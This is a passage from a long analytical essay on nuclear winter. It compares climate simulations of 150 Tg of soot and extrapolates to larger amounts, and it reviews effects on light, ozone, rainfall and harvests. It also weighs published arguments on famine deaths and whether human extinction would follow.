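The last of the six corrections is the largest, and changing the targets removes only part of it. *Nuclear winter* lowers the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere from Toon's 80 percent to between 6 and 20 percent. The 6 percent figure comes from the Los Alamos simulations and is probably too low for a humid firestorm.

The post uses the Australian bushfires as a check. They burned about 400 Tg of wood, which would have made 1.3 to 4 Tg of soot at the post's emission factors. Studies found 0.4 to 0.9 Tg of particles in the stratosphere, of which 2.5 percent was black carbon, which implies that only about 2 percent of the soot got there. But at the National Academies' lower emission factor for forest fires, 0.5 g/kg, the bushfires made only 0.2 Tg of soot, and 5 to 11 percent of it reached the stratosphere.

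That is still far below 80 percent. But most of a bushfire burns as a moving front, which lifts smoke less than a fire across a whole district does. By the author's figures, the oil fires in Kuwait released 8 Tg of soot without a noticeable effect on the climate, but they are an even weaker comparison because they burned at separate wellheads over many months, and each was far less powerful than a burning city.

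The author also cites a study in which Robock looked for cooling after the firebombing of the Second World War and found no significant drop in temperature. This is very weak evidence either way, because the fires made too little soot to cause noticeable cooling. The fires in Tokyo, Dresden and Hiroshima together covered about 59 km². At the average rate in the 2008 scenario, they would have put 0.03 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. Dozens of other cities burned too, but even twenty times that amount would be little more than a tenth of the 5 Tg in a regional war, and it would have been spread over months of raids.

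If we drop the first two corrections, use the right yield for the fifth and accept the author's values for everything else, the remaining factors multiply to between 12 and about 100. The smoke from a worldwide attack with every warhead would shrink from 450 Tg to between 5 and 40 Tg. So if the author's other values are right, an attacker who chose targets for smoke could do far more damage to the climate than the war described in the post, but the smoke would still fall well short of 150 Tg.

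Most of that reduction comes from assuming that a smaller share of the soot rises. With 11 tonnes of fuel per person, burning every city on Earth would put about 60 Tg of soot into the stratosphere if only 6 percent of it rose that high, compared with 800 Tg under Toon's assumption.

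## How the climate responds to 150 Tg and more

Estimates of the soot that today's warheads could put into the stratosphere run from a few teragrams (Tg) to about 800 Tg. Climate modellers have concentrated on 150 Tg, which they have simulated with two detailed models of the atmosphere and ocean. In both, the world's average temperature falls by about 9°C and most of the sunlight disappears for years. Much less evidence exists for larger amounts, and some of it comes from simulations of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

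### Two simulations of the same amount

*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) used ModelE, a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. It simulated ten years, with 150 Tg of soot added high in the troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May of the first year. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a newer model, WACCM4, and ran it for twenty years. WACCM4 has a finer grid, extends higher into the atmosphere, and simulates how soot particles stick together and grow.

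The two papers justify the figure of 150 Tg differently. The 2007 paper used it as roughly the amount of soot that the whole world's arsenal, then about 5,000 Mt, would produce. The 2019 paper rounded down Toon's figure of 180 Tg, which comes from 4,400 warheads with a combined yield of only 440 Mt. The climate results hold for 150 Tg of soot from any source, but they can't be used to work out how many warheads it would take to make that much.

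| | ModelE (2007) | WACCM4 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle radius | fixed at 0.1 micrometres | grows to more than 1 micrometre |
| Light absorbed per gram of soot | 2.0 m² | 5.5 m² |
| Peak global cooling | about 9°C | about 9.5°C |
| Sunlight at the ground, first six months | 30–40% of normal | 30–40% of normal |
| Largest loss of global rainfall | 47% | 58% |
| E-folding time of the soot | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
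| Soot left after ten years | 19 Tg | less than 2 Tg |
| Cooling after ten years or more | about 4°C | 0.5–1°C |

In both simulations, self-lofting carries the soot far into the stratosphere, and in WACCM4 some of it reaches about 80 km. The soot covers most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and begins to reach the Southern Hemisphere a week later. Sunlight at the ground falls by up to about 100 watts per square metre, from a normal average of about 160. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which had the largest effect on sunlight of any twentieth-century eruption, reduced it by about 4 watts per square metre, and its particles cleared with an e-folding time of one year.

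The cold lasts longest in ModelE because its particles stay small and fall slowly. In WACCM4, sunlight stays below 40 percent of normal for three years but recovers after about ten. The oceans cool and warm slowly, so temperatures lag behind the light. According to Robock and colleagues, the world was about 5°C cooler than today at the depth of the last ice age. Both models produce more cooling than that, within about a year instead of over thousands of years.

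The world would still not freeze over. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 14°C, so a fall of 9 or 10°C would leave it at about 5°C, with the tropics well above that.

The two models come from different institutions and handle soot and radiation differently, so their agreement gives the results some support. But Alan Robock worked on both studies, and both start with the same mass of soot, in the same places and on the same date. Each team ran its soot case only once, which is acceptable because the change is so much larger than ordinary variations in weather. Neither simulation tested whether that much soot would rise so high, which is the serious doubt about the 150 Tg case.

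### Interiors, coasts and the southern hemisphere

Cooling where people live is greater than the global average, because oceans cover about 70 percent of the Earth and cool much less than land. Summer cooling over the Northern Hemisphere's continents is two or three times the global average. In ModelE, summers are more than 20°C colder than normal over large parts of North America and more than 30°C colder over much of Eurasia. In WACCM4, both continents stay 20°C or more below normal for up to three summers.

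Iowa, in the middle of North America, is an extreme example. In WACCM4, temperatures there drop below freezing in May, within a week of the soot injection. Over the next 730 days, the nightly low rises above freezing only once. In the second summer, average temperatures are below 0°C as far south as northern Texas. Ukraine is not quite as cold as Iowa in the first summer, but it has frequent frosts through the third. The frost-free season shrinks to less than 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and to less than 25 days everywhere in Russia.

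Places near the sea stay warmer because water loses heat slowly and the wind carries some of that heat ashore. In China, only the southeast stays above freezing in summer. Scandinavia and the seas north of Eurasia are warmer than normal during the first two winters, though the Arctic stays below freezing on average. Soot over the middle latitudes still absorbs sunlight in winter, while the pole is dark, and the growing temperature contrast strengthens the winds around the pole. These winds draw mild Atlantic air northward. After about three years, the ocean has cooled too much for this warming to continue.

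Distance from the fires protects the Southern Hemisphere for only about two weeks, until the soot begins to arrive. Its large area of ocean helps throughout. In both models the Southern Ocean cools less than other regions, although Robock and colleagues find that the southern continents still cool a lot. A coast or island in the far south would therefore have a much milder climate than Iowa or Ukraine, but it would also lose most of its sunlight.

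This pattern might change if an attacker burned cities all over the world. Both simulations start with all the smoke over the United States and Russia. A worldwide attack would also release smoke in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, so the southern continents would darken sooner. Tropical sunlight is stronger, so the soot there might rise faster. Since winds spread the soot around the globe within weeks, the difference would probably be greatest in the first few months.

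### Less rain, in different places

Less water evaporates from cold oceans and cold ground, so less rain falls. In both models, global rainfall drops by about 30 percent in the first few months. It keeps declining as the oceans cool and reaches its minimum three to four years after the war.

The summer monsoon, which brings most of southern Asia's rain, depends on land being warmer than the sea. The soot cools land faster than water and removes that difference. In WACCM4 the monsoon collapses and does not return for at least seven years. In ModelE it also weakens, but less. The belt of heavy rain near the equator normally lies 3 or 4 degrees north of it on average. Within months it shifts as far as 2.5 degrees south, because the Northern Hemisphere cools more than the Southern.

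Some dry regions become wetter, including the Sahara and deserts in Australia, South America and southern Africa. Rainfall also increases over the eastern tropical Pacific, more than doubling in some areas. That change resembles El Niño, a warming of the eastern Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world and normally lasts about a year. *A Large, Sustained El Niño-Like Response To Nuclear Conflict*, based on six simulations with 5 to 150 Tg of soot, reports that the El Niño-like change would last nearly seven years.

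Rainfall in any one place is much harder to predict than the global average. The National Academies warn that models may simulate clouds poorly with this much soot in the air, and that the response of individual rivers is not well understood. The prediction that the world would lose about half its rain is therefore more reliable than the prediction that a particular desert would get more.

### Why twice the soot would not do twice the harm

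In a ModelE run with 50 Tg of soot, a third of the 150 Tg amount, the effect on sunlight and rain was about half as large, and the effect on temperature slightly less than half. Each additional teragram has less effect because the soot already in the air blocks much of the light. Robock and colleagues did not consider the 50 Tg result cold enough to call a nuclear winter, though they expected it to be severe.

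A simple formula describes this:

I = I₀e^(−τ)

I₀ is the light reaching the top of the soot layer, and I is the light that gets through. The optical depth, τ, measures how opaque the layer is. If we count only absorption, τ equals the mass of soot above each square metre multiplied by the light-absorbing area of each gram. Spread evenly over the Earth, 150 Tg is 0.29 grams per square metre. With WACCM4's value of 5.5 m² per gram, τ is 1.6, and e^(−1.6) is 0.20, so a fifth of the light gets through.

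| Soot | Optical depth | Light blocked | Light remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Tg | 0.5 | 42% | 58% |
| 150 Tg | 1.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 300 Tg | 3.2 | 96% | 4% |
| 450 Tg | 4.8 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 800 Tg | 8.6 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Tripling the soot from 50 to 150 Tg nearly doubles the light it blocks, much as in ModelE. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the soot in ModelE absorbed less light per gram. Doubling the soot from 150 to 300 Tg blocks only a fifth more light.

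The formula leaves out scattering, in which particles deflect light without absorbing it. Some scattered light returns to space and some still reaches the ground. The formula also assumes an even layer with the Sun directly overhead. In a real layer, slanting light passes through more soot, but a patchy layer lets through more light overall than an even layer with the same amount of soot. For 150 Tg, 30 to 40 percent of the light reached the ground in the climate models, compared with 20 percent from the formula, so the formula shows the shape of the curve better than the exact values.

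Saturation matters for temperature because temperature depends on how much sunlight the ground loses. With 150 Tg of smoke, the ground already loses 60 to 70 percent of its sunlight in the two models. Total darkness would make that loss only 1.4 to 1.7 times as large.

Although the cooling roughly levels off above 150 Tg, the light left for plants keeps falling steeply. In the table, soot blocks 80 percent of the light at 150 Tg and 96 percent at 300 Tg, so the remaining light drops from 20 to 4 percent, a fifth of what it was.

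### Crowded particles fall sooner

Soot also tends to leave the air faster when there is more of it. Particles that are closer together collide more often, and in WACCM4 they stick together in chains and clumps. Their average radius grows from about 0.1 micrometres to more than 1 micrometre in the first two years. Larger particles fall out of the stratosphere faster.

Soot particles with a radius of about 0.3 to 0.6 micrometres intercept light especially well, and most of the soot grows through that size range during the first few months. The soot in WACCM4 therefore blocks more sunlight than the soot in ModelE until about the seventh year, even though WACCM4 loses soot faster. The larger particles shorten the winter only later.

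Dense soot also shades itself. The upper part of the layer absorbs the sunlight that would have heated the lower part, so the lower part rises less. In ModelE the e-folding time falls from about 6 years with 5 Tg to 5.5 years with 50 Tg and 4.6 years with 150 Tg, although the particles in these runs cannot grow. (The 5 Tg run also started nearer the equator with blacker soot, so it is not a clean comparison.)

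The cold surface weakens the circulation that carries air through the stratosphere and eventually brings soot down, which would keep the soot up longer. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation, the circulation's vertical motion slowed by more than 80 percent for up to four years, but particle growth outweighed this effect.

The simulation also left out two processes that might make the real winter end somewhat sooner. City smoke contains organic compounds as well as black carbon, and these compounds might make the particles larger and shorten their stay in the atmosphere. Chemical reactions in sunlight could also remove some of the soot. Both processes would make less difference to the first two years, when the cold is worst.

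### Ozone and ultraviolet light

The heat that lifts the soot also damages the ozone layer. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet-B (UV-B), the main cause of sunburn. In WACCM4, the air where most of the ozone lies is more than 100°C hotter than normal for about three years. Reactions that destroy ozone run faster in hot air, and extra water vapour entering the stratosphere speeds up the destruction. The smoke also blocks the sunlight that would make new ozone.

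*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used an existing simulation of 150 Tg of smoke to study how ozone loss would affect people's skin. At the worst point in the simulation, the world has lost about 75 percent of its ozone, and the tropics about 65 percent.

For the first several years, less ultraviolet light reaches the ground than before the war because the soot absorbs it. UV-B falls by roughly 90 percent within six months. But the soot clears faster than the ozone recovers, so UV-B rises above normal in about the seventh year and averages about 40 percent above normal in the eighth and ninth. The team that ran the simulation had estimated a rise of about 20 percent, so the size of the increase is uncertain even for this one model run.

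The rise is much greater in some places. In the simulation, the UV index, a scale of sunburn risk, exceeds 35 in the tropics for several years and 45 near the South Pole during summers. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. In the worst years, people with light brown skin could safely stay outdoors for less than 15 minutes across most of the world.

Even so, Xu and colleagues estimate that 150 Tg of soot would slightly reduce deaths from skin cancer, by about 8,500 in the first 15 years, because the dark years would prevent more deaths than the bright years would cause. They estimate that a regional war with 5 Tg would cause 5,300 to 9,800 additional deaths over 10 to 15 years, since its thinner smoke gives little shade. These estimates assume the population of the year 2000, no deaths from the war or hunger, and no change in people's habits. They are useful for comparing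 the two wars, but not for predicting how many people would die of skin cancer after either one.

The ozone loss could be worse than earlier simulations found, because burning cities release chlorine and bromine as well as soot. When Yook and colleagues included these elements in a 2025 simulation of a 5 Tg war, the loss rose from about 25 percent to about 40 percent. Xu and colleagues had no such simulation for 150 Tg, but smoke from an attack on all the world's cities would contain far more of both elements.

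Ultraviolet light is still unlikely to kill everyone. It would peak years after the worst of the cold and dark, and people could protect themselves with clothing, shade and work at dawn or dusk. The harm to crops and to the plankton that feed fish might matter more, because they can't take shelter. Nobody has yet measured how large that harm would be. The harm would come just as light and warmth were returning, so it could slow the survivors' recovery.

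### The asteroid of 66 million years ago

An asteroid about 10 km across struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago, and the impact led to far more than 150 Tg of soot. Much of the Earth's vegetation apparently burned, and geologists find the soot in rocks of that age. About three quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

In 2017 Charles Bardeen, Brian Toon and others used an earlier version of Coupe's soot model to simulate the climate after the impact, with soot injections ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of teragrams. Coupe and colleagues report that light at the ground fell far below 1 percent of normal. Biologists generally assume that photosynthesis in the ocean largely stops at 1 percent of surface light. With the amount of soot estimated from the rocks, it stayed too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year.

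With 150 Tg of soot, the standard severe case, the world as a whole still receives 30 to 40 percent of its normal sunlight. Parts of the polar regions receive less than 5 percent during the first summer, but no large region goes completely dark for long. Ten thousand Tg is 67 times as much soot, and ten times what would come from burning every city on Earth at 11 tonnes of fuel per person.

Two processes that would limit the cooling appear only at these extreme amounts of soot. First, the soot layer becomes so hot that the heat it radiates down to the dark ground offsets part of the cooling. In the 150 Tg simulations, however, the ground receives less heat than normal from the air above it, because the lower atmosphere has cooled too. Second, after the asteroid impact, parts of the stratosphere filled with so much water vapour that clouds formed there, and their rain quickly removed the soot.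 WACCM4's stratosphere also becomes more humid after 150 Tg, but not enough to speed up the removal. The maximum cooling from a very large injection therefore can't be estimated by simply multiplying the 150 Tg result.

Soot may not have been the main cause of the extinction. The impact also threw up fine rock dust and struck sulphur-rich rock, and the sulphur would have formed a reflective haze like that of a giant volcanic eruption. Researchers disagree about which of the three darkened and cooled the Earth most. If it was dust or sulphur, we can learn little from the extinction about how much soot is deadly.

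Nuclear weapons would make less ash than the asteroid, as Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American, but that doesn't settle whether a nuclear winter could end humanity. The effects of soot saturate, so they don't shrink in proportion to the amount. If the asteroid made 15,000 Tg of soot, 150 Tg is only 1 percent of that, yet it would remove more than half of the world's sunlight for years.

The asteroid comparison is also limited because a mass extinction differs from the extinction of one species. It may take much less to kill one species than to kill three quarters of them. Like many of the animals the asteroid killed, humans are large, need a lot of food and raise few young. Most people also depend on a handful of crops. However, small mammals, birds, crocodiles and turtles survived something far worse than 150 Tg of soot, and they had no grain stores, fire or boats. The asteroid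 shows that some animals can live through a year or more of near darkness, but human survival would depend on what people could find to eat.

### Between 150 and 1,000 Tg

Modellers have covered the range up to 150 Tg fairly well, with runs at 5, 50 and 150 Tg and several amounts in between. The nuclear war simulations by Robock, Coupe and their colleagues stop at 150 Tg. The asteroid simulations cover soot injections from hundreds of teragrams to much larger amounts, but they represent a different event, in which the soot comes from fires over most of the world's land.

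Two studies from the 1980s used more than 150 Tg of smoke, but only part of that smoke was soot. Turco's group (TTAPS) used 225 Tg in 1983, and Curt Covey and two co-authors used 200 Tg in 1984. At the 30 percent black carbon in the main TTAPS scenario, 225 Tg of smoke would contain about 68 Tg of soot. Covey's runs also covered only 20 days.

The amounts of smoke most relevant to a smoke-maximizing attack are therefore among the least studied. They are about 450 Tg for a worldwide attack and 800 Tg for burning every city. Critics of Toon's assumptions would put the worldwide attack at 5 to 40 Tg, which would cause milder cooling than in the 50 Tg run. The effects of 450 or 800 Tg can only be estimated until someone simulates those amounts specifically.

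The cooling would probably be greater than in the 150 Tg case, but less than twice as great. If cooling grows in proportion to the sunlight lost, as it roughly did between 50 and 150 Tg, total darkness would cool the world by 14 to 16°C instead of 9.5°C. That would bring the global average temperature close to freezing, with the continents far below freezing and much of the tropical ocean still above it. This estimate ignores the extra heat from the soot layer, which would reduce the cooling, and how long the darkness would last, which could increase it.

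Light is harder to estimate and may matter more. By the simple formula, about 430 Tg would reduce sunlight to 1 percent of normal, the level at which photosynthesis largely stops. But the formula removes too much light at 150 Tg, where the climate models left 30 to 40 percent. Scaling up from the models' results gives a threshold of 570 to 750 Tg. A worldwide attack that produced 450 Tg would be near or below the threshold, and one that produced 800 Tg would be above it. Many crops need far more than 1 percent of normal light, so harvests would fail well before photosynthesis stopped everywhere.

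The rate at which soot clears gives a rough estimate of how long the deepest darkness would last. With an e-folding time of 3.5 years, as in WACCM4, 800 Tg would take about three months to fall to 750 Tg and about two years to fall to 430 Tg. Two years is probably too long, because larger injections should clear faster as their particles are more crowded. The remaining soot would still be several times the 150 Tg of the standard severe case, and would take another three or four years to fall to that level.

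## Whether anyone would survive

Most of the deaths in a nuclear winter would come from hunger. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that more than 5 billion people could die if a war between Russia and the United States put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. By the same estimate, more than a billion people would still have enough food to live. Extinction would require all of them to die too, regardless of where they lived or how much food they had stored.

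### From soot to harvests

Xia's group, which included Robock and Toon, connected three models. A climate model calculated the weather after six soot injections, from 5 to 150 Tg. A crop model used that weather to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the growth of grazing grass. A fishery model calculated the ocean catch from sea surface temperature and plankton growth. The group assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the average of the four modeled crops.

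In the 150 Tg case, the air over the world's cropland cools by up to 15°C, and harvests of the four crops fall by about 90 percent three to four years after the war. The sea cools more slowly than the land, so plankton growth falls by only 37 percent. But wild sea fish supply 0.5 percent of the calories people eat, so even a normal catch could not replace the lost harvests.

To get from harvests to deaths, the group also had to make assumptions about how people would behave:

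- countries stop trading food
- people eat all the stored food in the first year
- farmers keep planting the same crops on the same land
- each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day, roughly the least a person can live on, to as many people as it can, and nothing to the rest

The table gives results for the second year, assuming people eat half the grain that would have fed livestock. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year the food data come from.

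| Soot | Change in the world's food | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | −77% | 5.3 billion |

In the mildest case (5 Tg), the world has more food than before because people eat grain that would have fed animals, but 255 million people in countries that import much of their food have none. Ending trade would have left about 5 percent of the world's people without enough food in 2010 even with no war, so the hunger in this case comes mainly from the assumption that trade stops.

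At 150 Tg, the lost harvests matter much more than trade. The average person in 2010 ate about 2,300 kilocalories a day, not counting household waste. A fall of 77 percent leaves about 520, far less than a body uses at rest. If everyone shared the food equally, nearly everyone would starve. A fifth of humanity survives in the calculation only because they get all the food. If countries could also send food across borders to wherever it would keep someone alive, the number of survivors would rise from about 1.4 billion to perhaps 1.8 billion.

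No government would ration food so ruthlessly from the first day. Many people would eat for months and then die anyway, leaving less food for the survivors. The toll could therefore be well above 5.3 billion, even if the model's harvest estimates are correct. The 5.3 billion also leaves out the 360 million people the group expected the explosions to kill.

### Where food would remain

Food losses differ greatly between countries. In the second year of the 150 Tg case, China, France, Russia and the United States each lose about 99 percent of their food, while Pakistan loses 84 percent and India 65 percent. India had about 1.2 billion people in 2010, so the remaining third of its food could feed some 400 million people on their usual diet.

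The Indian result is probably too optimistic, because the crop model assumes that irrigated fields always have enough water. The same climate model predicts that the summer monsoon would fail for years, so rivers and wells would run low long before the rain returned.

Australia is the main exception to the famine. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of Australians' calories. In the model, Australia's wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows, because the cooler weather suits the crop. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Xia's group expects that both would receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

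Much of the evidence for Australia comes from one crop in one model. That model leaves out killing frosts, which can destroy a crop in a single night, as well as ultraviolet light, pollinators and the supply of seed. It treats all wheat as spring wheat, although winter wheat would face colder weather. The group ran the climate model only once for 150 Tg, so unusual weather in that run could have affected the result for any one region. It's reasonable to expect Australia to do better than Ukraine or Iowa, but not to count on a normal Australian harvest.

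In these results, even the worst-hit countries keep a little food. The United States loses 99.1 percent of its food, and the remaining 0.9 percent would feed nearly 3 million people at their usual diet. That remainder is well within the model's error, so we can't conclude that 3 million Americans would live. But in a country that large, a 99 percent loss can still leave food for millions of people.

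Xia's group rightly treats fish as a minor source of food for the world, but fishing could also feed more than enough people for the species to survive. Fish supply half a percent of the world's calories, which is enough for more than 30 million people. If the catch fell by nine tenths because plankton grew slowly and most boats had no fuel, it could still feed about 3 million.

### What could lower the toll

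Farmers whose crops kept dying would change what they planted or where. They could move production towards the tropics and the coasts, choose varieties that ripen quickly, or replace maize and rice with crops that tolerate cold. Xia's group acknowledges that such changes would increase harvests but left them for later research. Farmers would need the right seed in the right place by the first or second planting season, while their countries were collapsing. Moving crops to warmer ground would also not be enough where they got too little light.

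People could also turn to food that needs little or no sunlight. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, points to work on this by ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Xia's group lists several of the options:

- seaweed, which grows in dim water
- mushrooms, which grow on dead wood
- insects
- sugar made from plant fibre
- protein from bacteria that live on methane or hydrogen

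Seaweed needs light, but it is a good choice in the 150 Tg case because some light remains and the sea cools less than the land. Mushrooms and bacteria could grow in complete darkness. Bacterial protein and sugar from fibre need factories, electricity and skilled workers, and an attack that burned the world's cities would destroy much of that industry. Mushrooms need much less equipment but provide few calories. These foods might therefore save far fewer people after a worldwide attack than after a regional war. A small town with logs, a coastline and a few skilled people could still produce some of them.

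Xia's group assumes that the world's stored food is gone after the first year, which is sensible if the whole population shares it. But Ladish expects small groups to seize and guard some of the stores, giving themselves years to find other food. If the stores could feed 8 billion people for four months, they could feed 80 million for 33 years, provided the food did not spoil. Nobody would divide the stores so neatly, but the more unequally people shared them, the longer some of the food would last.

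Remote islands combine several of these advantages. The sea keeps them milder than the interiors of continents, provides fish and seaweed, and makes them hard for hungry people to reach once ships run short of fuel. New Zealand and Australia also have far more farmland per person than most countries. They are usually good candidates for refuges because a war between the nuclear powers might leave them unharmed, but an attacker who burned cities worldwide could burn theirs too. Their farms and small towns would then have to manage without the fuel, spare parts and medicine that the cities supply.

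### What could raise the toll

Modern farms depend on industry for tractor diesel, fertilizer for most grain, and power for irrigation pumps. Xia's group did not account for shortages of any of these. The omission matters most for the countries that do best in the model. Australia and New Zealand import most of their refined fuel, so a good wheat crop could rot in the field or never reach a town. People could go back to farming with hand tools and animals, but few know how, and at first there would not be enough animals.

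Disorder could waste stored food. Looters might burn a store or eat next year's seed, and a group with ten years of food might lose it in a single raid. Disease would spread more easily among hungry people in crowded shelters. Xia's group did not model any of this, and doing so would be difficult because there is no comparable collapse to learn from.

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, would harm many survivors but probably would not kill them all. Ladish argues that wind spreads it unevenly and that its radiation drops to survivable levels within weeks, so people in shelters could wait out the worst. He also expects much of the Southern Hemisphere to receive little fallout, though this assumes nobody attacks it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the world's warheads could not fully irradiate all usable farmland. Survivors would still face more cancer and some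 contaminated food and water while already weakened by hunger.

Ultraviolet light would rise above normal only after several years. It could reduce outdoor harvests, but by then each survivor would have a lot of empty land to plant.

These problems could occur together and be worse in combination than their separate effects suggest. A village might cope with frost if it had fuel, or with a fuel shortage if its harvest were good, but fail if it had neither fuel nor a good harvest. This is a good reason to expect more deaths than Xia's group calculated. It doesn't show that every village would fail, because the problems would be less severe in some places than in others.

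### How few survivors are enough

If 4,000 of 8 billion people survived, in line with Vermeer's minimum of a few thousand, that would be one person in 2 million. Xia's group found that in the 150 Tg case there would be enough food for about one person in five. Extinction would require several hundred thousand times fewer survivors than that.

The death tolls in the table can't be extended to cover that gap. The share of people without food rises from 37 percent at 47 Tg to 80 percent at 150 Tg, and a line through those two points would reach 100 percent at about 200 Tg. But those shares come from national averages and a climate grid with squares roughly 200 km or more across, which are too coarse to show a sheltered bay, a greenhouse heated by a hot spring or a full grain silo. As conditions worsen, people in average places die first and the survivors are increasingly those in unusual places,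 so the death rate among the first 7 billion people is weak evidence of what would happen to the last 10,000.

A simple model shows what separate groups add. Suppose there are n groups, each large enough to last, and each has an independent chance s of getting through. Then

chance that every group fails = (1 − s)ⁿ

If 100 groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all of them die is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so humanity very probably survives even though almost every group dies.

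The weak point is the word "independent". The same smoke would darken the sky over all of the groups, so they might all fail for the same reason. If c is the chance that conditions become worse than any group could bear, then

chance of extinction = c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ

With c at 10 percent, the chance of extinction is about 10.5 percent, and adding another thousand groups would not bring it below 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. Having many widely dispersed groups protects humanity against bad luck, raids and local crop failures, but not against a condition that is fatal everywhere, so an argument for extinction has to identify such a condition.

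It is hard to find an effect of 150 Tg of soot that would kill everyone. Some light would remain, the tropics and many coasts would stay above freezing, and fish would survive. Humanity would go extinct only if the people in all of those places died for some other reason.

### When there is much more soot

On Toon's assumptions, a worldwide attack with every warhead could put about 450 Tg of smoke into the upper atmosphere. Burning every city could put 800 Tg there. No one has published a food study for either amount. Extrapolating the climate models' sunlight results to 450 Tg gives 3 to 6 percent of normal light, which is too little for ordinary crops. At 800 Tg, it would be too dark for photosynthesis, and the plankton that feed the fish would also begin to die.

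If the soot cleared with an e-folding time of 3.5 years, 450 Tg would take about four years to fall to 150 Tg and about eight to fall to 47 Tg, the amount at which harvests in the crop model drop by up to half. Starting from 800 Tg, reaching those levels would take about six and ten years. Denser soot should clear faster than this, but the cold ocean would delay warming. A group that relied on farming or fishing might therefore need other food for most of a decade.

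Stored grain could last ten years. A person who eats 1,911 kilocalories a day needs about 200 kg of grain a year, or 2 tonnes over the decade, so a community of 5,000 would need 10,000 tonnes. A large grain ship carries around 60,000 tonnes, enough to feed 30,000 people for that long. Many grain stores are in farming districts, far from any city that would burn, and dry grain keeps well in the cold.

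People living off a grain store would also need protein, fat, vitamins and fuel for heat, and they would have to keep seed alive for the first real planting. Above all, they would have to realize within weeks how long the darkness would last, and turn others away. Most groups would fail to do this, but with thousands of stores around the world, it is hard to believe that none would succeed, whether through foresight, force or isolation.

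Stored food limits how many people could live this way, but that limit is far above a few thousand. So even at 800 Tg, darkness alone would probably not kill everyone. It would, however, remove most of the refuges that would remain after 150 Tg, and survival would depend on far fewer places that already had food stored. Human survival is therefore less certain at 800 Tg than in the standard severe case, but no study has measured by how much.

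### The claim of a mass extinction

One of the most pessimistic forecasts comes from Steven Starr, a scientist at the University of Missouri and senior scientist at Physicians for Social Responsibility. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, he writes that nuclear winter would cause a mass extinction similar to the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that most humans and large animals would starve. He bases this on up to 180 Tg of soot, one to three years of daily frosts in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia, and probably a decade or more without growing seasons. He also asks whether the few survivors could live in a radioactive and toxic environment.

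Starr's claim about most people agrees with Xia's results. He has much weaker grounds for extending his conclusions from the farming regions of the north to the whole planet. He describes a decade with no food, but Xia's group finds that, with about as much soot, nearly a quarter of the world's food would be left in the second year. Starr estimates that the Southern Hemisphere would lose 35 percent of its sunlight, half the loss in the north. Later climate simulations suggest a larger loss in the south, though not a total one.

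Starr himself calls it "debatable" whether nuclear winter could cause human extinction. He considers that debate unwinnable and unnecessary, since the danger is intolerable either way. That is a fair argument for getting rid of nuclear weapons, because people can oppose the deaths of billions without knowing whether the last thousand people would die, but it isn't evidence about whether they would.

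### Why Ladish puts the risk below 1 percent

Ladish concludes that even a war in which the major powers used their complete arsenals would have less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. He wrote when the world had about 14,000 warheads, somewhat more than today. He considers whether blast, radiation or climate effects could kill everyone, and finds only the climate effects remotely plausible.

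He gives three reasons for doubting that a nuclear winter would end humanity. Some people would survive even the winter that Robock and colleagues predict, because farming would remain possible near the equator and people can adapt. He thinks the climate studies probably overestimate the smoke, because he finds the Los Alamos group more convincing than its critics. And military planners know about nuclear winter, so they can avoid targeting cities.

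An attacker seeking the most smoke would do the opposite of what those planners might do, so the last reason doesn't apply here. The second reason applies in part. Less soot may reach the stratosphere than Toon assumes, whoever chooses the targets, but the Los Alamos simulations don't provide a safe upper limit. Ladish's case that some people would survive the smokiest attack therefore depends mainly on their ability to adapt by living in almost any climate, eating stored food and finding new sources of food. These are good reasons to expect some survivors at 150 Tg, but he did not test them against 450 or 800 Tg.

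Ladish also reports a much lower estimate from Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 simulation of 150 Tg. When the researcher Carl Shulman asked how likely that winter was to cause human extinction, Oman put the chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He thought extinction very unlikely even though his own results on cooling are among the most alarming in the field. But Oman is an expert on the atmosphere, not on famine or social collapse, and Ladish writes that one expert's opinion is no substitute for a deep analysis.

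Numbers such as these are hard to check. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, research on human extinction deals with events that are extremely rare, have never happened, or involve several interacting dangers, so experts often rely on their own judgement. He considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, and calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters together. His review also mentions the eruption of the Toba volcano 74,000 years ago. Newer evidence suggests that it did not nearly wipe out humanity, although researchers once thought it had. People with stone tools survived whatever cooling it caused, but this is only weak evidence about survival in a winter with far less light.

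### The RAND study

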